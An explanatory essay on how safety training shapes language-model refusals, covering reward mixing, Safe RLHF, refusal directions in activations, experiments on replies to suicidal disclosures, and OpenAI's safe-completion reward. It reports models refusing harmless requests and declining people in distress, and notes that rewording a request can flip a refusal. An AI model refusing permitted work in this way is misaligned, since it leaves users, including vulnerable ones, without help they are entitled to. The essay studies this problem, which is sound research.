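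The team trained reward models on mixtures from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data, in steps of 10%. A reward model trained on only one kind did worse than random guessing on the other. This makes sense for disallowed requests, where the answer that best fulfils the request is often the most harmful. Mixed data worked much better, especially in large models. When the researchers made harmlessness count ten times as much in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

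The conflict is only partial, however. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models trained on harmlessness did better than those trained on helpfulness at some helpfulness tests, which penalise answers that look helpful but are misleading or imprecise. The models trained on helpfulness still did best on standard helpfulness tests.

Many of Anthropic's early chatbots also gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think the models had been trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A chatbot can score well on a harmful request by saying it can't answer, which is easy to learn. The raters had picked out the worst answers, so the data also contained little information about what an excellent reply would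 look like. The team partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured how the amount of safety data affects a model's responses. They fine-tuned small open models on 20,000 general instructions and added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of which were refusals. Without safety examples, the main model gave unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples made its responses substantially less harmful without lowering its scores on standard tests of ability.

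With 2,000 examples, the model responded to more than half of a set of 50 safe questions as though they were dangerous. The set was built to cause this error, with questions such as how to kill weeds, so the rate would be lower in ordinary use. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that one cause was the lack of boundary prompts, which are training examples resembling those questions. Standard tests of ability did not reveal the damage.

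The form of the safety examples also mattered. Models trained to refuse harmful questions were more likely to comply with harmful instructions than models trained to refuse instructions with similar content, so training a model to refuse one way of asking does not fully teach it to refuse another.

### Safe RLHF: a limit on harm

A developer who mixes data has to guess the right proportions in advance. Safe RLHF, a method from Peking University, adjusts the balance during training instead. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked raters to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so that nobody had to decide which should count for more. They used the first set of rankings to train a reward model, R, and the second to train a cost model, C, which gives positive scores to harmful answers and negative scores to harmless ones. The aim is then to

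*maximise E[R(y, x)] subject to E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0*

where x is a prompt, y is the model's answer and E is the average over prompts and answers. The developer chooses d, and a higher value makes the limit on harm stricter. In plain terms, the model should be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm below a set level.

The method trains towards this goal by combining the two parts into a single quantity, E[R] − λ(E[C] + d), and adjusting the model to increase it. The number λ sets how much weight harm gets. It rises while the model is breaking the limit, so training concentrates on safety, and falls when the model is well within the limit, so training can focus more on helpfulness. Human evaluators found a small open model, Alpaca-7B, both more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of this training.

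The limit has two weaknesses for the requests discussed here. First, it applies to the average, so many very safe answers can offset a few dangerous ones. The researchers originally applied the limit to every answer, but changed it to an average because the stricter version was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. Second, over-refusal has no matching limit. A refusal normally satisfies the existing limit, and only the helpfulness reward discourages the model from refusing too much.

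Later work focuses on enforcing the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet the limit, and proposes a version that provides this guarantee with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing λ with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the model is writing an answer and leaves the model itself unchanged. These methods may make the limit more reliable, but a stricter limit on harm does not by itself teach a model which alarming questions are harmless.

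### Reasoning about the policy

With the methods above, the model has to infer the policy from rewards and examples. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its reasoning models o1 and o3, teaches the policy more directly. It trains the model to consider the rules in the intermediate steps it writes before answering.

Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI trains reasoning models to follow a safety policy. OpenAI first gives a model a prompt and the relevant policy, and tells it to consult the policy, decide whether to comply or refuse, and answer accordingly. Another model, which can also see the policy, filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then fine-tunes the first model on the remaining reasoning and answers but removes the policy from the prompts, so the model learns to apply the rules without seeing them. Finally, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to reward the model based on whether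 it refused correctly.

Considering what policy allows should help a model avoid both errors, because it then has less need to rely on alarming words. But according to *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), training models to reason about a user's intent has only partly reduced over-refusal. Many prompts have both a harmful and a harmless reading, and ordinary safety training can teach a model to stop reasoning as soon as it detects the harmful one. The paper's method uses competing rewards to train the model to reason through risky interpretations and still give a safe answer, which reduced over-refusal. The paper also warns that a model that explores such readings without reliable control may become easier to manipulate.

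Other recent methods use rewards that account for both harmful answers and needless refusals, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. *AlphaAlign* (2025) rewards refusals of harmful requests only if the model justifies them, penalises over-refusals and separately rewards good answers to harmless prompts. It reports fewer errors of both kinds with no loss of general ability. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) scores answers to harmful prompts for safety, and answers to harmless and ambiguous prompts for how well they complete the task. This worked better than using one general reward for all prompts, and adding ambiguous prompts reduced refusals while maintaining safety. One drawback is that answers to prompts classed as harmful earn nothing for helpfulness, so a cold refusal can score as well as a kind one. OpenAI's later safe-completion reward scores every answer for both safety and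 helpfulness.

Research on boundary prompts includes *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which defines the boundary as a set of paired prompts that share a topic and differ only in what the user wants. It uses these pairs to test where a model starts refusing. Its main experiments use political prompts. Pairs about self-harm would be harder to write, because a person's intent may be unclear from a single message and can change during a conversation.

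## Why training on dangerous requests changes answers to people in distress

A model uses many of the same parameters to answer questions on different subjects, so training it to refuse requests for dangerous chemicals also adjusts parameters it uses to reply to someone who writes about wanting to die. This can make it more likely to refuse to help people in distress, and experiments since 2024 have begun to show how this happens.

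### Shared words and shared training data

Developers often train models to refuse requests on many subjects at once. The safety dataset in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) has seven categories, including "suicide & self-harm" and "guns & illegal weapons". *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of risks that classes both self-harm and the handling of hazardous materials as physical harm. If a dataset pairs all of these subjects with nearly the same apology, it gives a model little basis for answering a message about suicide differently from a request for a weapon.

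Xue and colleagues proposed that harmless wording can become a trigger for refusal. To test this, they took harmful prompts from a training set and had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent while keeping the rest. For instance, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. Before safety training, an open model that seldom refused anything declined 3.63% of these harmless requests. After training only on harmful prompts and refusals, it declined all of them. When the training gave more weight to ordinary harmless instructions than to refusals, it still declined 71.37%. That same model declined 45.38% of versions reworded so loosely that they had lost several original details.

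In another test, the refusals spread to questions with no alarming words. The researchers trained the same model on refusals together with about 22,000 general instructions, and it refused 95.75% of a set of school mathematics problems. When they replaced the general instructions with just 248 harmless requests derived from the harmful ones, it refused 0.99%. It still refused 59.21% of the hard prompts in OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that look toxic, and it answered somewhat more of the harmful requests than before.

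The stock apology also contributes to the problem. In one experiment, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on 256 harmful queries and put a standard refusal sentence only in the answers to queries containing a chosen keyword, such as "kill". The other answers only explained what was wrong with the request. The paper concludes that a regular form of response and its association with particular words both affect how often a model refuses harmless questions. Even a fixed opening with no safety language produced more false refusals than explanations alone.

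*Safety for Whom?* provides the clearest evidence that refusal training on one subject changes answers on others. It trained the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. The model's average rate of unsafe responses on three broad safety tests, which cover many other subjects, fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But the model also refused 74% of the XSTest questions that sound dangerous but are safe, up from 2% before training. The improvement in safety may therefore come largely from a general tendency to refuse.

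In a separate comparison, adding paired harmful and harmless political prompts to the training data cut refusals of new harmless prompts from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of harmful ones fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. None of these experiments trained a model on chemical requests alone and then tested it on disclosures of suicidal thoughts. But if the effects of training on political propaganda can spread this widely, a developer can't assume that training on chemical requests will change only answers about chemistry.

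### One direction for refusal, or several

The way models represent refusal internally may partly explain this effect. A model turns the text of a message into long lists of numbers called activations. A direction is a pattern in those numbers that can be present strongly, weakly or not at all.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared the activations of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, on harmful and harmless instructions. It found a single direction in each model that largely controlled whether the model refused. Strengthening this direction made the models refuse harmless requests too. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

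If refusals on different subjects all depend on one direction, training on one subject could affect the others. Training that makes alarming words activate that direction would make refusal more likely wherever those words appear, including in a message from someone who needs help.

A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026), complicates this account. It examined 11 groups of prompts that models decline for different reasons. Some asked for help with crime, some asked for advice that needs a qualified professional, and others were too incomplete to answer. Each group had its own direction. The cosine similarity between pairs of these directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was typically 0.4 to 0.6.

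Even so, strengthening any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused. As they refused more harmful prompts, they also refused more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details. Joad and colleagues found that the different types of refusal share a core of internal features, along with others specific to a subject or style. A model could therefore learn to decline messages about self-harm more warmly and still decline too many of them.

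### Recognising harm without refusing, and refusing without recognising harm

A model that refuses a harmless question may not have mistaken it for a harmful one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, 2025) found a direction for harmfulness in model activations that is distinct from the one for refusal. At the end of the user's message, the activations mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, while just before the answer began, they mainly reflected whether the model was about to refuse. When the model wrongly refused a harmless request, its activations resembled those for other harmless requests at the earlier point and those for refused requests at the later one.

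The researchers tested whether the two directions do different things by asking models if a harmless request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from no to yes. Strengthening the refusal direction generally left the answer unchanged, even though it made models refuse the request itself.

Zhao and colleagues also report that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. They suggest this may be why fine-tuning a model to accept unsafe requests in one area can damage its safety in others, since the training may act on a refusal signal that the areas share. A shared signal would also explain why refusals spread, though the researchers offer it only as a possible cause.

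*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) adds evidence that safety training mainly strengthens the computation that turns recognition of harm into a refusal. Harmful and harmless prompts were already distinguishable in the activations of base models, which have had only pretraining, and later training did not consistently make the difference clearer.

The separation between the two signals varies by model and kind of harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between them in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Park and colleagues isolated the part of the harm signal specific to each of 11 risks and strengthened it while three models processed harmless instructions. Strengthening the signal for hate and harassment made Qwen2.5-7B 60.6 percentage points more likely to classify an instruction as potentially harmful, but the model refused only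 1.0% of the instructions. Strengthening the signal for illegal activity raised that likelihood by only 5.1 points, yet the model refused 7.1%.

In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) showed that simple classifiers can also detect self-harm posts from a model's activations. The model processes text in successive layers, and the posts were easiest to detect in the last 3–7% of them. But a model that gets better at detecting posts about self-harm may not get better at replying to them.

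### How *Risk and Refusal* tested replies to disclosures

The experiment by Goel and colleagues in October 2026 brought these questions together. It used 1,504 posts from a Reddit community for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 social-media posts from a dataset for detecting self-harm, and 243 posts from X that human annotators had labelled as self-harm. Each of the eight models replied to the posts under four conditions:

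- **Post only:** the model received the post and a general instruction to be kind and helpful.
- **Labels:** the model also received a description of what the post expressed. For the Reddit posts, an automatic classifier supplied labels such as loneliness or self-hate. For the others, the label was the human annotation for self-harm.
- **Protocol:** the model received the post and instructions developed with clinicians. These set out three levels of concern and explained how to acknowledge distress, ask about safety and direct the person to support.
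- **Both:** the model received the labels and the protocol.

The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it said outright that the model could not help. They also counted replies that referred the person elsewhere or offered generic sympathy, but only if those replies did not engage with what the person had written.

The risk in each reply was measured separately, using a checklist of 29 faults that covered inattention to distress, stigma, inaccurate information, uncritical agreement with harmful beliefs, and overconfidence. A reply with at least one fault was flagged. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, graded both measures, with no information about which model had replied or under which condition.

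### Predicting which disclosures a model will refuse

Goel and colleagues also built a refusal direction for each of the six open models from generic harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out any that mentioned suicide or self-harm. They then scored each post by how strongly this direction appeared in the model's activations before it replied, and checked whether the posts with high scores were the ones it refused.

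The measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen refused post scores higher than a randomly chosen post that the model answered. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every refused post scores above every answered one. Suppose two refused posts score 8 and 5, and three answered posts score 6, 3 and 1. Pairing each refused post with each answered post gives six pairs. The refused post scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

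A direction learned from requests for things like criminal help predicted fairly well which people in distress the models would refuse outright, with an AUROC of 0.73–0.90 for Phi-4-mini and 0.88–0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the collection. It was less accurate when referrals and generic sympathy also counted as refusals (0.68–0.77 for Phi-4-mini and 0.84–0.89 for Llama-3.1-8B).

The evidence for the other four open models is limited because they rarely refused. With the broader count on the self-harm detection dataset, the AUROC was 0.90 for Gemma-3-27B (24 refusals) and 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b (20 refusals), which is about the same as guessing.

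The direction could predict refusals without helping to cause them, if both simply follow from alarming content. In a causal test, reducing the direction's influence made both Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B refuse fewer disclosures. This supports the idea that a general refusal mechanism contributes to those refusals, but Goel and colleagues point out that it does not establish that the models interpret a disclosure as a harmful request.

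The replies did not become safer, however. The share of flagged replies rose in five of the six comparisons between models and collections, and in all six the models acknowledged the risk of suicide or self-harm less often. The change did not teach the models how to reply well when they stopped refusing.

### Labels and clinical guidance had different effects

Adding labels that told the model what each post was about led to a similar result. With them, Llama-3.1-8B refused 1.2% of the Reddit posts instead of 12.9%, but the share of flagged replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. That rise is too large to come only from posts the model had previously refused, so some of its other replies must have got worse too.

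The table shows results for five of the eight models on the Reddit posts. Each cell gives the percentage of posts refused, then the percentage of replies flagged.

| Model | Post only | Labels | Protocol | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phi-4-mini** | 21.5 / 49.3 | 18.6 / 59.4 | 10.7 / 5.2 | 0.7 / 3.0 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 12.9 / 55.5 | 1.2 / 71.8 | 1.4 / 2.6 | 0.1 / 2.7 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 3.3 / 39.4 | 1.2 / 56.7 | 0.9 / 3.1 | 0.3 / 2.5 |
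| **Gemma-3-27B** | 0.9 / 51.7 | 0.2 / 64.4 | 0.3 / 3.0 | 0.2 / 2.3 |
| **Gemini-3.8-Flash** | 0.4 / 17.8 | 0.6 / 18.6 | 0.3 / 2.2 | 0.3 / 1.9 |

Labels significantly increased the share of flagged replies to Reddit posts for four of the eight models and significantly reduced it for none. Most of the added faults were inattention to distress, even though the labels described that distress. The prompt also told the models not to mention the labels explicitly, which may have made them less likely to acknowledge the danger openly.

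The results were more mixed on the other two collections, where labels helped some models. On the self-harm detection dataset, labels reduced the share of flagged replies from MedGemma-1.5-4B, a small medical model, from 45.8% to 26.1%. Labels also made Gemma-3-27B's replies to the posts from X more responsive to distress, but the share with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. The errors included irrelevant or unreliable sources of support and unsuitable advice to escalate.

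The clinicians' protocol worked much better. On its own, it significantly reduced the share of flagged replies in 22 of 24 comparisons, all except gpt-oss-20b and Gemini-3.8-Flash on the posts from X. It also reduced refusals in the models that refused most. With labels and protocol together, the share of flagged replies fell in all 24 comparisons.

The protocol's instructions improved Phi-4-mini's replies by changing what it wrote, not only by making it refuse less. When the researchers made the model refuse more of the Reddit posts while it was following the protocol, the share of flagged replies stayed at 3.7%, compared with 44.7% for the same posts without the protocol.

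These figures may overstate how much the protocol would help a real person. The protocol tells the model to acknowledge danger and offer crisis support, and the checklist penalises replies that fail to respond to signs of danger, so the models were partly following instructions that matched the test. Clinicians helped validate the automated grading, but Goel and colleagues did not measure whether people felt supported or sought help afterwards.

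### Large commercial models

Most of the models in the experiment were small and open, and the two that refused most had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Only GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-3.8-Flash were available solely as commercial services, and neither is its company's strongest model. The researchers could not examine these two models' activations, so the experiment cannot show whether a general refusal direction contributes to refusals in ChatGPT or Gemini.

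GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-3.8-Flash already had low refusal rates. When it received only the post, GPT-4o-mini sometimes failed to engage but never refused outright, and Gemini-3.8-Flash failed to engage with 0.4–1.2% of posts. Making these models refuse less could improve them only a little, though even a rate of 1% could affect many people in a service with a very large number of users.

A model that engages with single posts may still engage less as a conversation continues. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) studied longer exchanges with the open model OLMo-2-32b and found that it became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of suicide risk accumulated. A test with one message per person would miss this change.

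Commercial chatbots still sometimes respond to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts as though it were a forbidden request. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama, 100 times each through the public app and 100 times through the developer interface. In one question, the user says they are having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice. In one reply printed in the paper, the chatbot apologises, says it cannot help with requests related to self-harm, and points to other resources, though a single example doesn't show how common such replies are.

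Refusal training does not explain every such reply. Across the five chatbots, 77.4% of answers through the developer interface addressed the question directly, compared with 62.2% in the apps. Companies may add moderation rules, hidden instructions or ready-made crisis messages to their apps, so an app can decline a question that the underlying model would answer. For this reason, Anthropic tests Claude's replies to messages about suicide and self-harm without its system prompt. Some of the reduction in the apps was probably desirable, because the gap was widest for questions that clinicians rated as riskier to answer.

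For a commercial model that already engages with nearly every disclosure, improving its replies probably matters more than reducing refusals further. Gemini-3.8-Flash refused only 0.4% of the Reddit posts before it received any guidance, yet the clinicians' protocol still reduced its flagged replies from 17.8% to 2.2%.

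## Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it introduced a training method called safe-completion, which rewards a model for giving as much help as policy allows. This replaced training that taught models simply to comply or refuse. In OpenAI's experiments, the new method made answers to dual-use requests safer and refusals more useful. The topics listed for those experiments did not include medical advice or self-harm, and two months later OpenAI had to update GPT-5 separately to improve its replies to people in distress.

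### The same question in two wordings

Under refusal training, a model has to judge from the prompt whether the user means harm. Yuan and colleagues show how this can fail, using two prompts about fireworks that request the same technical details. The first is worded like an engineering exercise, while the second begins with a request to explain how to do it. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had refusal training, answered the first in full, with figures and a list of parts, but refused the second in one sentence.

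In its reasoning, o3 treated the engineering version as a technical calculation. It treated the other version as a request for help with an explosive device and concluded that policy required a refusal. Either reading could be right, since the user might be planning a licensed display, doing homework or building a weapon. But the details are equally dangerous either way, so refusing one wording does little good if the model answers the other.

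GPT-5 declined to give the figures, even for the engineering version, and explained why. It pointed the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's documents, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier. A professional would still have to look up the figures, but would know where to find them.

### Three ways to respond

Safe-completion builds on deliberative alignment, which taught o3 to consult OpenAI's policies and then comply or refuse. With safe-completion, the model learns during supervised fine-tuning to choose between three kinds of response:

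- **Direct answer:** the model answers fully because the request is harmless.
- **Safe-completion:** the model gives general guidance without operational detail, because policy restricts the content but does not forbid it outright.
- **Refusal with redirection:** the model politely declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives, because it cannot safely fulfil any part of the request.

OpenAI uses "safe-completion" for both the training method and the partial answer. In one of its training examples, a user asks whether they could pay for some gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds hidden in a bag. In the model answer, the assistant declines to give advice on stealing, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

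### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

The bigger change is in reinforcement learning. Two reward models score each answer, and training uses the product of their scores:

*r = h × s*

Here *s* is safety and *h* is helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. An answer that fully follows policy gets a safety score of 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a minor or borderline violation gets a score in between.

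An answer can earn a high helpfulness score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by supporting the user's well-being and underlying goals. For example, it can be indirectly helpful by clearly explaining a refusal and offering relevant alternatives.

Some invented scores show the effect for a request for dangerous instructions.

| Answer | Helpfulness (*h*) | Safety (*s*) | Reward (*r*) |
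|---|---|---|---|
| **Full instructions** | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bare refusal** | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Refusal with useful alternatives** | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Training makes answers with higher rewards more likely, so here it favours the refusal with alternatives. A reward based only on whether the model correctly refused would be the same for both refusals. The formula also discourages over-refusal, because a full answer to a harmless question might earn 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while a bare refusal would still earn only 0.1.

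If the developer added the scores instead, helpfulness could make up for danger. With helpfulness counting double, full instructions would earn 1.8 and a bare refusal 1.2. Such weights can be hard to set, as *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) shows. It uses a weighted sum to train image-and-text models to ask clarifying questions. In early experiments, the weight on safety was about the same as the penalty for over-refusal, and the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. The final version gives safety a much larger weight.

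*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a hybrid reward that encourages safety, helpfulness and a low refusal rate. Rewarding safety alone would risk teaching the model to refuse everything.

Multiplying the scores still requires accurate grading. In the invented example, full instructions would earn more than the refusal with alternatives if the grader gave them a safety score above about 0.67. A grader that mistakes a severe violation for a minor one could therefore train the model to give the dangerous answer.

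Both reward models score only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* found that outcome rewards alone were not enough to teach a model to explore risky readings of a prompt and still finish with a safe answer. That model had only 1.5 billion parameters, however, and Yuan and colleagues think safe-completion works especially well with stronger models.

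### A new threshold for harm

A model trained to give partial answers needs a policy that permits them. Under OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour, whether the model should refuse depended on the prompt. The model had to refuse if the user wanted advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or if the request came too close to that. Yuan and colleagues consider this appropriate for early models such as the original GPT-4, but too blunt for newer models that can reason about finer distinctions.

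The new policy applies to the model's answer and prohibits "meaningful facilitation", which means materially lowering the barrier to a harmful act. An answer can do this by giving step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, suggesting ideas or disclosing sensitive data. For instance, the model may broadly describe the methods car thieves commonly use but may not provide a usable plan. By the same logic, it could explain in general terms why a chemical is dangerous but not help someone fix a failed attempt to make it.

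Under this policy, the model does not need to guess at hidden intentions. Intent matters only when a user clearly says that they want to hurt someone or destroy something, in which case the model should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

OpenAI has since announced new limits, some of which depend on the user. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises the company's post from October 30, 2026. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. If a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, it will also be more cautious with information that could be misused. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that users under 18 will get less practical information about weapons.

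### OpenAI's experiments

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. For the first pair, they trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. They matched the two versions in architecture, amount of safety training and all other training data. The second pair was two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

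The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT conversations. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model graded the answers and sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, leaning towards "malicious" in doubtful cases. Helpfulness scores ran from 1 to 4 and counted only for safe answers.

In the matched pair, safe-completion improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. The safety gains were larger between the released models, with GPT-5 Thinking scoring 9 percentage points higher than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

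When the safe-completion models gave unsafe answers, those answers also tended to be less harmful, graded by how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. A count of unsafe answers would not show this improvement, because a vague hint and a complete set of instructions each count as one failure.

Biology was a harder test because answers to ordinary research questions can contain dangerous information. OpenAI used 620 prompts about biological risk, including some harmless ones to check for over-refusal. In the matched pair, safe-completion raised helpfulness by about half a point with no change in safety. GPT-5 Thinking did substantially better than o3 on both measures.

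When GPT-5 Thinking gave an unsafe answer to one of these prompts, the grader rated the harm as moderate or high 14.7% of the time, compared with 42.7% for o3. These percentages cover only unsafe answers, so they do not measure how often a user would receive a seriously harmful one. The 14.7% includes 3.7% in the highest category, and in biology even a few such answers could matter a great deal.

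The researchers then asked people to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without knowing which model had written each answer. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy, so their ratings provide a check on the company's definition of safety.

| Human rating | Matched model, refusal training | Matched model, safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
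|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answers rated safe** | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| **Comparisons won on helpfulness** | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |
| **Average safety score, from 0 to 3** | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed safety and helpfulness together. Yuan and colleagues recruited the reviewers for their record on office work and do not describe them as specialists in chemistry or biology, so the reviewers may have missed some dangerous technical details.

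### How much of the gain comes from safe-completion

GPT-5 differs from o3 in its architecture, training data and general ability, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of safe-completion. In human ratings, the average safety score rose by 0.06 in the matched pair and by 0.13 from o3 to GPT-5, so perhaps half of GPT-5's safety gain came from something else. The advantage in helpfulness was almost the same in both pairs, at 23 and 24 percentage points, which suggests that most of it came from safe-completion training. These estimates are rough because the two pairs started from different models.

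On OpenAI's helpfulness scale, a bare refusal gets 1, safety education or advice that improves the user's well-being gets 2, and useful alternatives get 3. A model could therefore gain one or two points on malicious prompts by explaining its refusals and offering alternatives, which the reward trained it to do. Such answers are more polite and sometimes more useful, but the large rise in helpfulness on these prompts does not mean that the model fulfilled more of the requests.

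In the matched pair, safe-completion made the model slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues say the extra failures were probably less severe, but the illicit category includes chemical weapons, and they report no separate result for chemical requests. A model trained to offer helpful alternatives may include too much detail in them. Anthropic found a similar fault in Claude Fable 5.1.

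OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the faster, non-reasoning version of GPT-5, which also had safe-completion training, broke policy significantly less often than GPT-4o in tests of illicit advice. OpenAI credits safe-completion for this improvement. The model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI judged the sexual-content failures to be minor.

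A larger gap is that the experiments provide no direct evidence about medical advice or self-harm, although they support a claim about crime and dangerous knowledge. In the main experiment, 67% of the prompts concerned illicit behaviour, 14% hate, 10% sensitive information and 9% erotic content. "Sensitive information" here means personal data, political manipulation and defamation, not health.

### Outside tests of partial answers

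Other researchers' tests of OpenAI's released models cannot replace the matched experiment. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks. Keeping the task the same makes it easier to see whether a model responds to a change in intent or just to the subject.

Their main score, like OpenAI's reward, multiplies safety by helpfulness, so an unsafe answer scores zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ranked first of 20 models with 0.56 out of 1, and the average was 0.42. A perfect score is unrealistic because a model can often give little safe help with a malicious request. On dual-use prompts alone, GPT-5.4 scored 0.63. But GPT-5.4 also generated the test prompts, which may have affected its result.

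The study also raises doubts about whether keeping answers general makes them safe. When models stayed on the requested topic but kept the answer high-level, 58% of their answers were unsafe, slightly more than the 52% for direct answers. An answer without steps can still reveal how something works or where its weak points are. When models instead turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that, only 19% of their answers were unsafe.

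The form of the answer may not have caused the difference in these rates, because models may have chosen high-level answers for the riskiest prompts. The automatic grader was also less reliable on dual-use answers. Its harm ratings differed from the human average by 0.78 points on a four-level scale, while each human rater differed from the average of the other raters by 0.56. Even so, the results suggest that a model should look for a safer task it can help with instead of just leaving out the steps.

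The wording of a request also still mattered. Uppaal and colleagues tested five phrasings of each dual-use request. On average across the models, all five answers were safe for 53% of requests, all were unsafe for 21%, and the rest were mixed. GPT-5.4's scores varied much less among its safe answers alone, which suggests that small changes in wording could move it from a safe answer to an unsafe one. Safe-completion was meant to reduce this brittleness but evidently has not eliminated it.

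When GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe answer, it had often failed to act on its own judgement. When it was shown the prompt again and asked how a model should respond, it often chose a limited answer or a refusal. This fits the earlier finding that recognising harm and acting on it are partly separate inside a model. Better detection of dangerous requests would not fix these failures.

On average, dangerous substances were one of the two areas where the 20 models were least likely to stay safe across all three versions of a task. Yet their dual-use answers on this subject scored well for safe helpfulness. Models were also less consistently safe when explaining or troubleshooting than when writing a plan. An explanation or diagnosis can reveal the same information as a plan but is harder to recognise as instructions.

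Partial answers still seem to be uncommon in some settings. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on dual-use prompts about biological research. GPT-5.5 refused 87.2% of them outright and partly complied with 6.8%. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini refused 27.2% and partly complied with 21.3%. OpenAI applies extra safeguards to biology and chemistry, so these refusals may not reflect safe-completion training alone.

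*DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models with images and text. To succeed, a model had to complete the harmless part of a task and warn the user about harmful content in the picture. The GPT-5 family did best, but succeeded only 7.9% of the time on average. Training that works for written requests may work less well for images, or the models may have helped without giving the warning the test required.

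### Whether it helps with medical and self-harm questions

OpenAI's reward should in principle suit conversations about self-harm. It can give a high score to a reply that withholds a method but responds warmly and suggests support, and a low score to a cold refusal. But this requires a safety policy that covers the conversation and a helpfulness grader that can identify a good reply. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it said it was still developing its tests for emotional distress.

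Two months later, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, concluded that the new approach had made matters worse. It sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse (Quinn, *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*). GPT-5 gave harmful responses to 63 and GPT-4o to 52 (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show*). The group blamed safe-completion, which it considers less effective than refusals at preventing unsafe answers (MLex, 2025, *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says*).

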